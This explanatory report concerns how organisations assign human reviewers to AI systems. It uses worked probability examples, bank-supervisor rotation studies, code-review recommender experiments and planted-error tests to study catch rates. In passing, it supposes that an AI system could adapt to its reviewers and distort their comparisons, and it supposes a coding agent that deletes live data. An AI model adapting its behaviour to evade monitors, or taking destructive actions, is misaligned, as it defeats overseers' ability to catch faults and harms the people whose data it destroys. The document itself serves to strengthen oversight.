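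Evaluators have asked for protections of their own. According to NDTV, METR proposed the day before Anthropic's announcement that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and be open about redactions and limits on access. Apollo Research negotiated the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". Readers can use that explanation to see where a finding might be hidden, though the right does not get the finding published.

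A limit of five or seven years, like those for auditors and government inspectors, would not yet affect any of these teams. Adopting one now would add little work, since relearning the company every five years would take about 1% of a team's time on the assumption above. But a limit would do little for independence as long as the company chooses the evaluators and decides whether to have them back.

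## What fixed and rotating assignments reveal about errors

Complacency and lost independence are changes in how a reviewer behaves. But even if reviewers' behaviour never changes, who reviews which system affects how likely an organisation is to discover a recurring fault, and whether it can tell a worse system from a stricter reviewer. The radiologists, reviewers and flag rates in the examples below are invented.

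### Blind spots

Suppose a hospital has two AI systems that draft scan reports, and each system puts a finding on the wrong side of the body five times. One radiologist seldom thinks to check the side and notices 5% of these errors. A colleague notices 55%.

If each radiologist always reviews the same system, the first has a 95% chance of missing each of these errors and a 0.95⁵, or 77%, chance of missing all five, which leaves a 23% chance of noticing the fault. The colleague has a 0.45⁵, or 2%, chance of missing all five, and so a 98% chance of noticing it. The average chance for the two systems is about 60%.

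If the hospital instead picks one of the two radiologists at random for each report, an error has a 30% chance of being noticed, the average of 5% and 55%. The chance that all five errors get through is 0.7⁵, or 17%, so the hospital has an 83% chance of discovering the fault in each system.

The catch rate for single errors is 30% under both fixed and random assignment. Under fixed assignment, some of those catches are redundant, because the colleague notices an average of 2.75 of the five errors in one system, and the hospital learns something new only from the first. Random assignment spreads the same number of catches over both systems.

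In general, if p is a reviewer's chance of noticing the error and it occurs n times:

fixed: 1 − average of (1 − p)ⁿ

random: 1 − (1 − average p)ⁿ

| Times the error occurs in each system | Noticed at least once, fixed | Noticed at least once, random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 45% | 51% |
| 5 | 60% | 83% |
| 10 | 70% | 97% |
| 20 | 82% | 99.9% |

Random assignment gives a higher average chance of discovery than fixed assignment whenever the reviewers' detection rates differ and the error occurs more than once. With two occurrences, the difference equals the variance of the reviewers' rates (0.25², or 6.25 percentage points). If both radiologists noticed 30% of the errors, there would be no difference. Taking turns can do better than random assignment. If each radiologist saw two or three of the five errors in each system, the average chance of discovery would be about 87%.

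The hospital could give both systems to the better radiologist, which would raise the chance to 98%. But that radiologist may be worse at noticing other errors, such as faint bleeds. If the two radiologists' rates were reversed for faint bleeds, and both kinds of error were equally common, each would catch 30% of errors overall and neither would be the better reviewer. Under fixed assignment, each system would then have one kind of fault that its reviewer had only a 23% chance of ever noticing.

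People trained in different methods can miss very different faults. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) used data from an experiment in which computer science students looked for eight planted faults in each of two simulated railway signalling programs. Twenty-seven students read the code, and 36 tested what the program did. One fault was missed by 94% of the testers but only 15% of the code readers, and another by 81% of the code readers but only 28% of the testers.

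From these rates, the researchers calculated how many faults different pairs would miss. In the second program, two checkers would miss 25.3% on average and two testers 32.9%, but one of each would miss only 17.9%. The figures for the first program were 23.5%, 28.2% and 19.9%. The students did not work in pairs, and their training had given them different methods. Two radiologists who trained at the same hospital may use similar methods, as two checkers do.

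### How much familiarity would have to add

Stable pairing might make up for its disadvantage if reviewers who knew a system well noticed more of its errors. Suppose familiarity adds the same amount, g, to both radiologists' rates, and that radiologists who move around gain nothing. Fixed assignment draws level when the average chance of missing all five errors is the same as under random assignment:

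((0.95 − g)⁵ + (0.45 − g)⁵) ÷ 2 = 0.7⁵

If g is 10 percentage points, fixed assignment gives a 78% chance of discovery. If g is 15 points, the chance is just over 83%, so fixed assignment needs a gain of roughly 15 points. The radiologists would then notice 20% and 70% of the errors instead of 5% and 55%.

For the first radiologist, that means becoming four times as good at noticing a kind of error they now catch only one time in twenty. Because they catch so few, they would have little chance to learn without outcome feedback. The studies of inspectors, in which repeat visits were associated with less reliable or less complete findings, give no reason to expect a gain this large. Radiologists who rotate would also get to know both systems to some extent, so the required gain would be even larger.

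### When the first catch is enough

The chance of noticing an error at least once matters most when someone can fix the underlying fault. Once a radiologist reports that a system has confused left and right, the supplier can fix the system and the hospital can search old reports for the same mistake. Earlier errors still matter, but the hospital can correct many of them.

A coding agent that sometimes deletes live data is different because catching the fourth deletion does not bring back what the first three destroyed. If nobody can fix the underlying fault, each catch prevents only that deletion, and fixed and rotating assignments both stop 30% of deletions. Even a small benefit from familiarity would then favour stable pairing. If familiarity added 15 percentage points, long-standing reviewers would stop 45% of deletions.

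Many cases fall between these two. Suppose the deletions are irreversible, but the developer fixes the agent as soon as a reviewer catches one. With the original rates of 5% and 55%, an average of 2.6 of the five deletions would go through under fixed assignment and 1.9 under random assignment. If nobody fixed the agent, the average would be 3.5 under either. Random assignment therefore helps even with irreversible actions, as long as someone fixes the agent after the first catch.

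### A strict reviewer or a worse system

Fixed assignment also makes it hard to compare systems. In the hospital example, the first radiologist would report an average of 0.25 left-right errors and the colleague 2.75. A manager comparing the two records would conclude that one system makes this error eleven times as often as the other, although both make it equally often.

The same problem affects overall flag rates. Suppose reviewer A always works with system X and flags 8% of its outputs, while reviewer B always works with system Y and flags 4%. A simple model is:

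flag rate = overall average + reviewer effect + system effect

Subtracting B's rate from A's gives:

(A's effect − B's effect) + (X's effect − Y's effect) = 4 percentage points

The flag rates of 8% and 4% may differ because reviewer A is stricter, because system X is worse, or both. More data from the same pairings would make the two rates more precise but would not show how much of the gap comes from each cause. If the reviewers swap systems, the manager gets two more flag rates, and the table shows three possible results.

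| A's flag rate on Y | B's flag rate on X | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 4% | A is stricter by 4 points, and the systems are alike |
| 4% | 8% | X is worse by 4 points, and the reviewers are alike |
| 6% | 6% | A is stricter by 2 points, and X is worse by 2 points |

If the reviewer and system effects add up, one of the new combinations is enough. When A reviews some of Y's outputs, comparing A's rates on X and Y shows how the systems differ, and comparing A's rate on Y with B's shows how the reviewers differ. Having B review some of X's outputs as well tests whether the effects do add up. If A flagged 8% of X's outputs and 2% of Y's, while B flagged 4% of both, neither reviewer would be stricter in general. A might just be good at noticing X's faults.

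The manager would need about 550 outputs for each combination to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between flag rates of 8% and 4%. A radiologist who checks 40 reports a day would take about 14 days to review that many.

### Linking many reviewers and systems

Economists have the same problem when they ask whether some firms pay more or just employ people who would earn more anywhere. Abowd, Kramarz and Margolis (1999), in *High Wage Workers and High Wage Firms*, studied over a million French workers at more than 500,000 employers. They divided pay into a part due to observable characteristics such as education, a part specific to the person, a part specific to the firm, and a remainder. Pay varied with both the person and the firm, but more with the person.

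This kind of analysis depends on workers who change employers. If everyone stayed at one firm for life, we could not tell from pay records whether a high-paying firm was generous or had hired unusually able staff. Reviewers who work with more than one AI system serve the same purpose as workers who change jobs.

To compare all the reviewers and systems, the manager needs a chain of shared assignments that connects them, but doesn't need to assign every reviewer to every system. If A reviews X and Y, and B reviews Y and Z, the manager can compare X with Z through Y. If instead A and B swap only between X and Y, while C and D swap only between Z and W, the manager can compare within each group but not between groups.

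Ten reviewers, each paired with one of ten systems, make ten of the 100 possible combinations. Connecting all the reviewers and systems takes at least 19, so nine more are enough if each one links pairs that were not already connected. Comparisons across long chains are less precise because the uncertainty at each link adds up, but an organisation does not need full rotation to distinguish differences between reviewers from differences between systems.

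### Bank supervisors who take turns

US banking law created something close to the swap. State-chartered banks answer to both a state and a federal supervisor, and a 1994 law led the two to take turns examining most of these banks, every 12 or 18 months. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this schedule to compare the ratings each supervisor gave the same bank, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5.

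The data covered 6,626 banks from 1996 to 2010. On average, federal supervisors rated the same bank 0.095 points worse than state supervisors did. Ratings seldom change, so even this small gap is about a third of the standard deviation of a single bank's ratings over time. Federal supervisors made 62% of the downgrades, and state supervisors made 55% of the upgrades. The gap was widest in ratings of management quality, where supervisors have the most discretion.

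The comparison works because the calendar, not a bank's condition, determined which supervisor examined it next. Without that rule, it could easily mislead. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) found that failing banks were more likely to face federal supervisors, so raw ratings would make those supervisors look harsher than they are. Weaker banks leave the rotation, so Agarwal and colleagues limited their study to banks rated 1 or 2 at the previous examination. Their estimate may not apply to banks in serious trouble.

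Banks also knew roughly when the federal supervisors would come, and some adjusted their accounts in the two quarters before. If this made the banks look healthier, the true gap in strictness is larger than 0.095. An AI system that adapted to its reviewers could similarly distort the results of a reviewer swap.

A difference in strictness between two supervisors does not show which one is right. Correia and colleagues used the rotation to study this question in the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that happened to get stricter supervision early in the crisis acknowledged more losses and were 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail, compared with an average failure rate of 3.4%. Those that failed closed about a year sooner and cost the deposit insurer less. This suggests that the stricter supervisors were responding to real problems, though their banks also lent less. Similarly, an organisation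 that finds one reviewer stricter than another needs confirmed outcomes to learn whether the extra flags are correct.

The bank study also shows a weakness in the blind-spot calculation, which assumes that a fault stays on record once one reviewer notices it. State supervisors partly reversed federal downgrades by upgrading banks more often. Both supervisors had overseen these banks at the same time before the rotation, and when they started taking turns, ratings became about 0.08 points more favourable than those of similar banks outside the scheme. Alternating with a lenient reviewer was therefore weaker than having both review each time. A hospital that rotates radiologists needs a rule that the next radiologist cannot close a reported fault without giving a reason.

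Individual examiners differ as well. Agarwal, Morais and colleagues (2024), in *Noisy Experts?*, estimated that at each examination, a bank that would otherwise be rated 2 has a 4.2% chance of getting an unsatisfactory rating and a 5% chance of getting a 1 because of who examines it. But the examiners' judgement was also informative, since the part of a rating that the bank's figures could not explain helped to predict later problems.

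### Hard cases and shared blind spots

A swap is informative only if the organisation assigns cases without regard to difficulty. Suppose two equally strict radiologists each flag 12% of reports on difficult scans and 2% of reports on easy ones. If 60% of the senior radiologist's scans are difficult and only 20% of the junior's are, the senior will flag 8% of reports (0.6 × 12% + 0.4 × 2%) and the junior 4%. If the hospital keeps giving the senior radiologist the same mix of scans after the swap, the senior will again flag 8%, and the hospital will wrongly conclude that the senior radiologist is stricter.

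Assigning reports at random within each system solves this. Where that is impractical, the hospital can at least check whether the assignment favoured anyone. Agarwal, Morais and colleagues ran such a check on bank examiners. They measured how tough each examiner was on other banks and found no relation between that toughness and the observable health of the bank being examined, or how its existing loans later performed.

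If the supplier updates system X between A's turn and B's, the hospital will be comparing two versions of the system as well as two people. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues write that the ideal experiment would send both supervisors to the same bank at the same time. This is easier with AI outputs, because two radiologists can independently review copies of the same reports.

Neither swapping nor double review will reveal an error that both radiologists miss. If each notices only 5% of left-right errors, the chance of discovering the fault in five occurrences is 23% however the hospital assigns the radiologists. Their flag rates might match, and the manager could take that as a sign that both were reliable. To find errors that both miss, the hospital would have to plant known errors, confirm a random sample of diagnoses, or bring in someone who checks reports differently.

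## Assignment schemes that combine a stable reviewer with rotation

An organisation can keep a reviewer who knows the system and still bring in other people often enough to catch what that reviewer misses. There are several ways to do this, which differ mainly in how much of the system's work each reviewer sees and in who can take over when a reviewer leaves.

### Five ways to review one coding agent

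Suppose a company uses a coding agent on its payment system. The agent proposes 240 changes a month, a careful review takes 20 minutes, and 12 developers know enough to do it. Reviewing every change once takes 80 hours a month, about half of one person's job. The company could assign the work in any of these ways:

- One permanent reviewer checks every change.
- A program picks one of the 12 developers at random for each change.
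- A stable reviewer checks every change, and each month a different colleague also checks 24 of them.
- A stable group of three developers takes turns, a week at a time.
- Two reviewers share the work in a staggered rotation. Each serves six months and one leaves every three months, so a newcomer always overlaps with someone who has at least three months' experience.

The table shows how long a reviewer would take to see a fault five times if it affects one change in 100. The number five is a guess, carried over from the earlier radiologist example.

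| Scheme | Changes each regular reviewer sees a month | Months to see the fault five times | Hours of review a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One permanent reviewer | 240 | 2 | 80 |
| Random assignment | 20 | 25 | 80 |
| Stable reviewer with a rotating second | 240 | 2 | 88 |
| Stable group of three | 80 | 6 | 80 |
| Staggered rotation with overlap | 120 | 4 | 80 |

A permanent reviewer learns the agent's faults fastest, but if that person resigns, the company has nobody who knows the agent. There is also nobody who would notice if the reviewer started to skim.

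Random assignment prevents most of this learning. A developer would need about two years to see the fault five times, so the company would have to rely on a shared log of errors. But 12 people with different blind spots see the agent's work, so someone is more likely to notice a recurring fault. The company can also compare how strict the developers are.

Adding a rotating second reviewer lets the company keep the stable reviewer's knowledge while testing it. If the stable reviewer catches 60% of errors, a newcomer catches 50%, and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 80% of the errors in the changes they both check (1 − 0.4 × 0.5). But if the second reviewer checks a random tenth of the changes, the overall catch rate rises only from 60% to 62%. If the company could identify the riskiest tenth, and that tenth contained half of all errors, the overall rate would be 70%. But a sample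 of risky changes would not show how well the stable reviewer handles ordinary ones, so the company should pick some of the 24 changes for second review at random. The second reviewer should also give a verdict before seeing the first one's, or each may rely on the other to read carefully.

A stable group can carry on when one member is ill or leaves, but its three members may come to share the same habits, and no outsider sees the work. Atomic Object's *How PR Reviews Were Stealing Our Team's Focus* describes a software team that adopted a schedule of this kind, in which each developer reviews on one or two days per sprint (a short planning period). The team made the change because constant switching between tasks was tiring people, not because it was missing errors.

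The staggered rotation brings in four new people a year, and all 12 developers serve within three years. But a reviewer working alone needs about four months to learn the fault, which leaves two months to use that knowledge. The overlap shortens the learning time because the newcomer can hear about the fault from a partner who has already seen it, though the newcomer may also pick up the partner's bad habits.

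### How software companies choose code reviewers

Many software companies have tools that recommend who should review a change. The obvious rule is to pick whoever wrote or reviewed the same files before, which pairs people with parts of the code. Mirsaeedi and Rigby (2020), in *Mitigating Turnover with Code Review Recommendation*, proposed also choosing reviewers to prepare for staff leaving, since a person who reviews a file learns about it. They judged recommenders on the reviewers' expertise, the core team's workload, and the number of files at risk, roughly those that at most one current developer knows.

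Hajari, Malmir and colleagues (2023) extended this work with simulations on past projects. Choosing people who had reviewed the files before raised the reviewers' expertise by 15% but put 60% more files at risk. Choosing people who would learn the most from a change cut expertise by 41%. A rule that balanced these aims raised expertise by 3%, made the workload 12% less concentrated and put 28% fewer files at risk. So a company can apparently spread knowledge without giving up expertise, although the simulations could not show whether the recommended reviewers would have caught more errors.

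Adding a reviewer is another option. In simulations from *The Cost vs the Benefit of Adding an Extra Code Reviewer*, giving a second reviewer to every change that touched poorly known files reduced the risk from turnover by 82%, but required extra reviews for 16.6% of all changes. A more selective rule reduced the risk by 42%, about half as much, with extra reviews for only 1.9% of changes. For the payment team, the first rule would add about 40 reviews a month and the second about five.

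Meta has tested its code reviewer recommenders in randomised experiments. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) reports that the most important input to one of them was how long a candidate had spent looking at the same author's changes in the previous 90 days. That recommender therefore tends to repeat existing pairings. But it predicts who is likely to do the review, and that person may not be the one who would catch the most errors.

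Meta then tried to spread the work by moving busy reviewers down the list of suggestions. Tests on past data suggested that the workload of the top-ranked reviewer would fall by 73%, but in use it fell by only 18%. When the top suggestion was someone with time but too little expertise, authors chose a more experienced person further down. A company that wants reviewers to rotate can't rely on suggestions if authors can ignore them.

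In another experiment, developers had asked a whole team for a review, and the program picked at random one of the three best candidates, all of whom knew the code. This cut the time that code changes spent in review by 11.6%, and Rigby and colleagues found no sign that reviewers spent less time reading them. Meta did not count the errors that reviewers caught.

A more recent Meta experiment comes closest to the scheme with a second reviewer. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to find the riskiest 5% of changes, and randomly gave about half of 15,794 of these changes an additional reviewer. Code authors also got a warning if they tried to proceed without approval from that reviewer or another highly recommended one. The share of changes whose final version fell below the risk threshold rose by 9.56%,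 while the time to process a change rose by only 0.45%.

That is a large benefit for a small added burden, if the risk score can be trusted. Authors could avoid the extra approval by reworking the code until its score fell, so some changes may have scored better without being safer. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the second reviewer from that of the warning.

Paraspatki and colleagues later compared two ways of choosing the additional reviewer. Reviewers chosen by a recommender that favoured people with recent, substantial involvement left 9.94% more comments, but the recommender had no detectable effect on how many changes ended below the threshold.

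### When an agent writes most of the code

Human reviewers now face far more code than these recommenders were built for. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, developers were opening 2.09 times as many pull requests each as in early 2025. The company's total was 3.1 times as high, but it had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

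| Share of pull requests with | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The share of human-reviewed pull requests that received a comment fell from about 44% to 31%, and silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure misses errors that nobody has found yet. The data also come from a single company with unusually generous access to AI tools, where developers chose when to start using them.

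Open-source projects, where anyone can propose a change, show even less human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found recorded human participation in only 15.9% of 33,596 pull requests written by agents, though some maintainers may have read the code without commenting. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests that people wrote with AI got no outside review or comment. Developers with little ownership of the code got approval faster than core members, although newcomers' work would usually deserve a closer look.

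The extra volume matters more because AI-written changes don't seem to be easier to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code. He et al. found no increase in rounds, but AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging.

The first consequence for stable pairing is that one person runs out of time. If the payment team's agent proposed 3.1 times as many changes, careful review would take 248 hours a month, or more than one and a half full-time jobs. A permanent reviewer who kept up by approving most changes unread would know little about the agent even after working with it for a long time.

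A stable group becomes more attractive at 744 changes a month, because each of three reviewers would see 248, slightly more than the permanent reviewer used to see alone. The company could then have three people who know the agent well instead of one, as long as it pays for the hours.

When AI writes most of the code, knowing an author can largely mean knowing the agent. By the end of the study, AI wrote about 90% of the pull requests at He's company. If ten developers use the same agent, someone who reviews all ten can move between them without losing much of that knowledge. Tools that recommend reviewers may need to account for this. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes a review process run largely by agents, in which human reviewers are still chosen by expertise, experience, workload and familiarity with the code. It does not list familiarity with the agent that wrote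 the code as a factor.

### How long an assignment should last

A company that rotates its reviewers has to decide how often to do it. Suppose, for illustration, that a new reviewer catches 50% of errors in the first month, 60% in the second and 70% in the third, after which attention slips and the catch rate falls by two percentage points a month. If every month has the same number of errors, the average catch rate is highest, at 63%, when the company changes reviewers every six months.

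| Length of assignment | Catch rate in the final month | Average over the assignment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 50% |
| 2 months | 60% | 55% |
| 3 months | 70% | 60% |
| 4 months | 68% | 62% |
| 5 months | 66% | 62.8% |
| 6 months | 64% | 63% |
| 7 months | 62% | 62.9% |
| 8 months | 60% | 62.5% |
| 12 months | 52% | 60% |

The best assignment length is six months, although the reviewer's catch rate peaks in the third, because a replacement would start again at 50%. Keeping a reviewer for another month raises the average catch rate as long as that month's rate is above the average for the assignment so far. This holds in the sixth month (64% against 62.8%) but not in the seventh (62% against 63%).

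Any assignment length from four to eight months gives an average within about one point of the best, so the company can wait within that range for a convenient moment to reassign the reviewer, such as the end of a project. If attention did not slip, the reviewer would stay at 70% and a longer assignment would always be better.

Updates to the agent can matter much more than the length of the assignment. Suppose a new version arrives every two months and returns the reviewer's catch rate to its starting level. The catch rate then alternates between 50% and 60%, and the average is 55% whether the reviewer stays for two months or two years. An update with a high compatibility score would lower the catch rate less.

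If good notes let a newcomer skip the first month and start at 60%, the average peaks at 66% for assignments of three or four months. Better notes therefore make it worthwhile to rotate more often. If the same notes also covered each new version, the average with updates every two months would be 65% instead of 55%, a bigger gain than the company could get by changing the length of the assignment.

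Overlapping the reviewers' terms makes the results steadier. In the staggered rotation, a reviewer in the first month (50%) shares the work with one in the fourth (68%), so the team catches 59%. It catches 63% the next month and 67% the month after, and then another newcomer arrives. The average is still 63%, but the worst month is 59% instead of 50%. This optimistically assumes that reviewers learn as fast from half the changes as from all of them.

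### Error logs, handover notes and retraining

If written records can replace part of a reviewer's experience, the company loses less expertise when it rotates people. A shared error log should record the kind of change, what went wrong, how the reviewer noticed, and which version of the agent made the mistake. Listing the version lets new reviewers skip entries about faults the supplier has since fixed. A log can pool what many reviewers have seen, but it contains only errors that somebody caught.

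Handover notes should cover what isn't in the log, such as which checks the departing reviewer had stopped doing and why. They should also record informal arrangements, such as who always checks currency conversions.

The notes also have to reach the right person. *Quantifying and mitigating turnover-induced knowledge loss* (It Will Never Work in Theory, 2021) summarises research by Rigby and colleagues on developers who left software projects, in which a recommender could identify the correct successor only 34% to 48% of the time. Before a reviewer leaves, a manager should probably ask them who should take over.

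People can read notes without understanding them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that AI companies test understanding with something like an oral exam. Auditors would pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If nobody could, the company would pause work that depends on it. After an expert leaves, people who continue to build on an important system would have about two months to show that they understand it. The auditors would also rotate, so that new people periodically examine each team.

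This proposal is untested, and the choice of two months is a judgement. But a company could try a small version with little effort. Before leaving, the departing reviewer could give the newcomer 20 old changes to review, some with known errors, and discuss the ones the newcomer got wrong.

A company can use the same exercise to retrain reviewers after an update to the agent, using past tasks on which the old and new versions differ. The best evidence for this is the grid experiment by Solomon and colleagues, but it tested whether people could tell a better version from a worse one, which is easier than finding a mistake in code.

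### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

A company can test these schemes by planting errors in the work under review. Someone other than the reviewer adds the errors, keeps a list of them, and removes any the reviewer misses before they reach customers.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies measure the share of planted flaws that get past both their automated monitors and their human reviewers. Companies should also report what their human reviewers caught by themselves. Suppose a company plants 100 flaws, the automated review catches 80, and the human reviewer catches 5 of the other 20. The combined catch rate is 85%, but the reviewer caught only 25% of the flaws that the automated review missed.

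Experts can do poorly on such tests even when they know the subject. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the ratings. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings (a d′ of about 1.1). They also often did not act on their doubts, revising their own ratings in 21% of the cases with a planted error and in 17% of the cases where the AI was right.

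The experts caught 29% of errors of two points on the rating scale and 55% of errors of four points. A company that plants only obvious mistakes will therefore overestimate how many real ones its reviewers catch. It could instead copy real errors from the shared log, although the log contains only errors that somebody noticed.

Planted errors also give imprecise results unless there are many of them. With 12 a month and a true catch rate of 60%, the 95% margin of error is about 28 points for one month and 11 points for six. The company could not detect a decline of two points a month in one reviewer's catch rate. It would have to combine results from many reviewers at the same stage of their assignments to find out whether their catch rates follow a curve like the one in the rotation example.

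If 5% of the agent's changes contain real errors, 12 planted ones would double the number of errors the payment reviewer sees. This may make the reviewer more alert, as the prevalence effect predicts, so the catch rate could fall once the company stops planting them.

### When to change the reviewer

Most signs of trouble are reasons to look more closely before changing the reviewer. The most direct sign is a drop in the catch rate on planted errors, if there are enough planted errors to make the rate reliable. Reading time gives an earlier warning. Rigby and colleagues mention a review tool that has tracked viewing time since 2006 to identify people who approve a change too quickly for its size. The median pull request at He's company grew from 35 lines to 61, so a reviewer who still spent 20 minutes on a median pull request would give each line a little over half as much time as before.

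If a reviewer spends less time reading each change because the queue has doubled, a replacement will have the same problem, so the company should add reviewers or send fewer changes to human review. If the queue has not grown, a break or a new reviewer makes more sense. When a second reviewer repeatedly finds one kind of error in changes the first approved, the company can send changes prone to that error to someone else and keep the first reviewer on the rest.

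Some situations justify a change in assignment regardless of the catch rate. A reviewer who becomes responsible for the agent's success, or who applies for a job at its supplier, has a reason not to report faults. If only one person understands the agent, the company should immediately start an overlap with a second reviewer, because that person may resign with little notice. A major update is also a good time to change reviewers, since the current reviewer's knowledge of the agent is then less useful.

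A fall in the number of errors a reviewer reports is not enough to justify replacing them, because the agent may have improved. A complaint from the developer whose work is under review is not enough either. Meta lets authors and reviewers replace the additional reviewer on a risky change, but asks for a reason, such as the reviewer being unavailable or lacking context. Without a record of these reasons, a developer could keep requesting replacements until they got a lenient reviewer.
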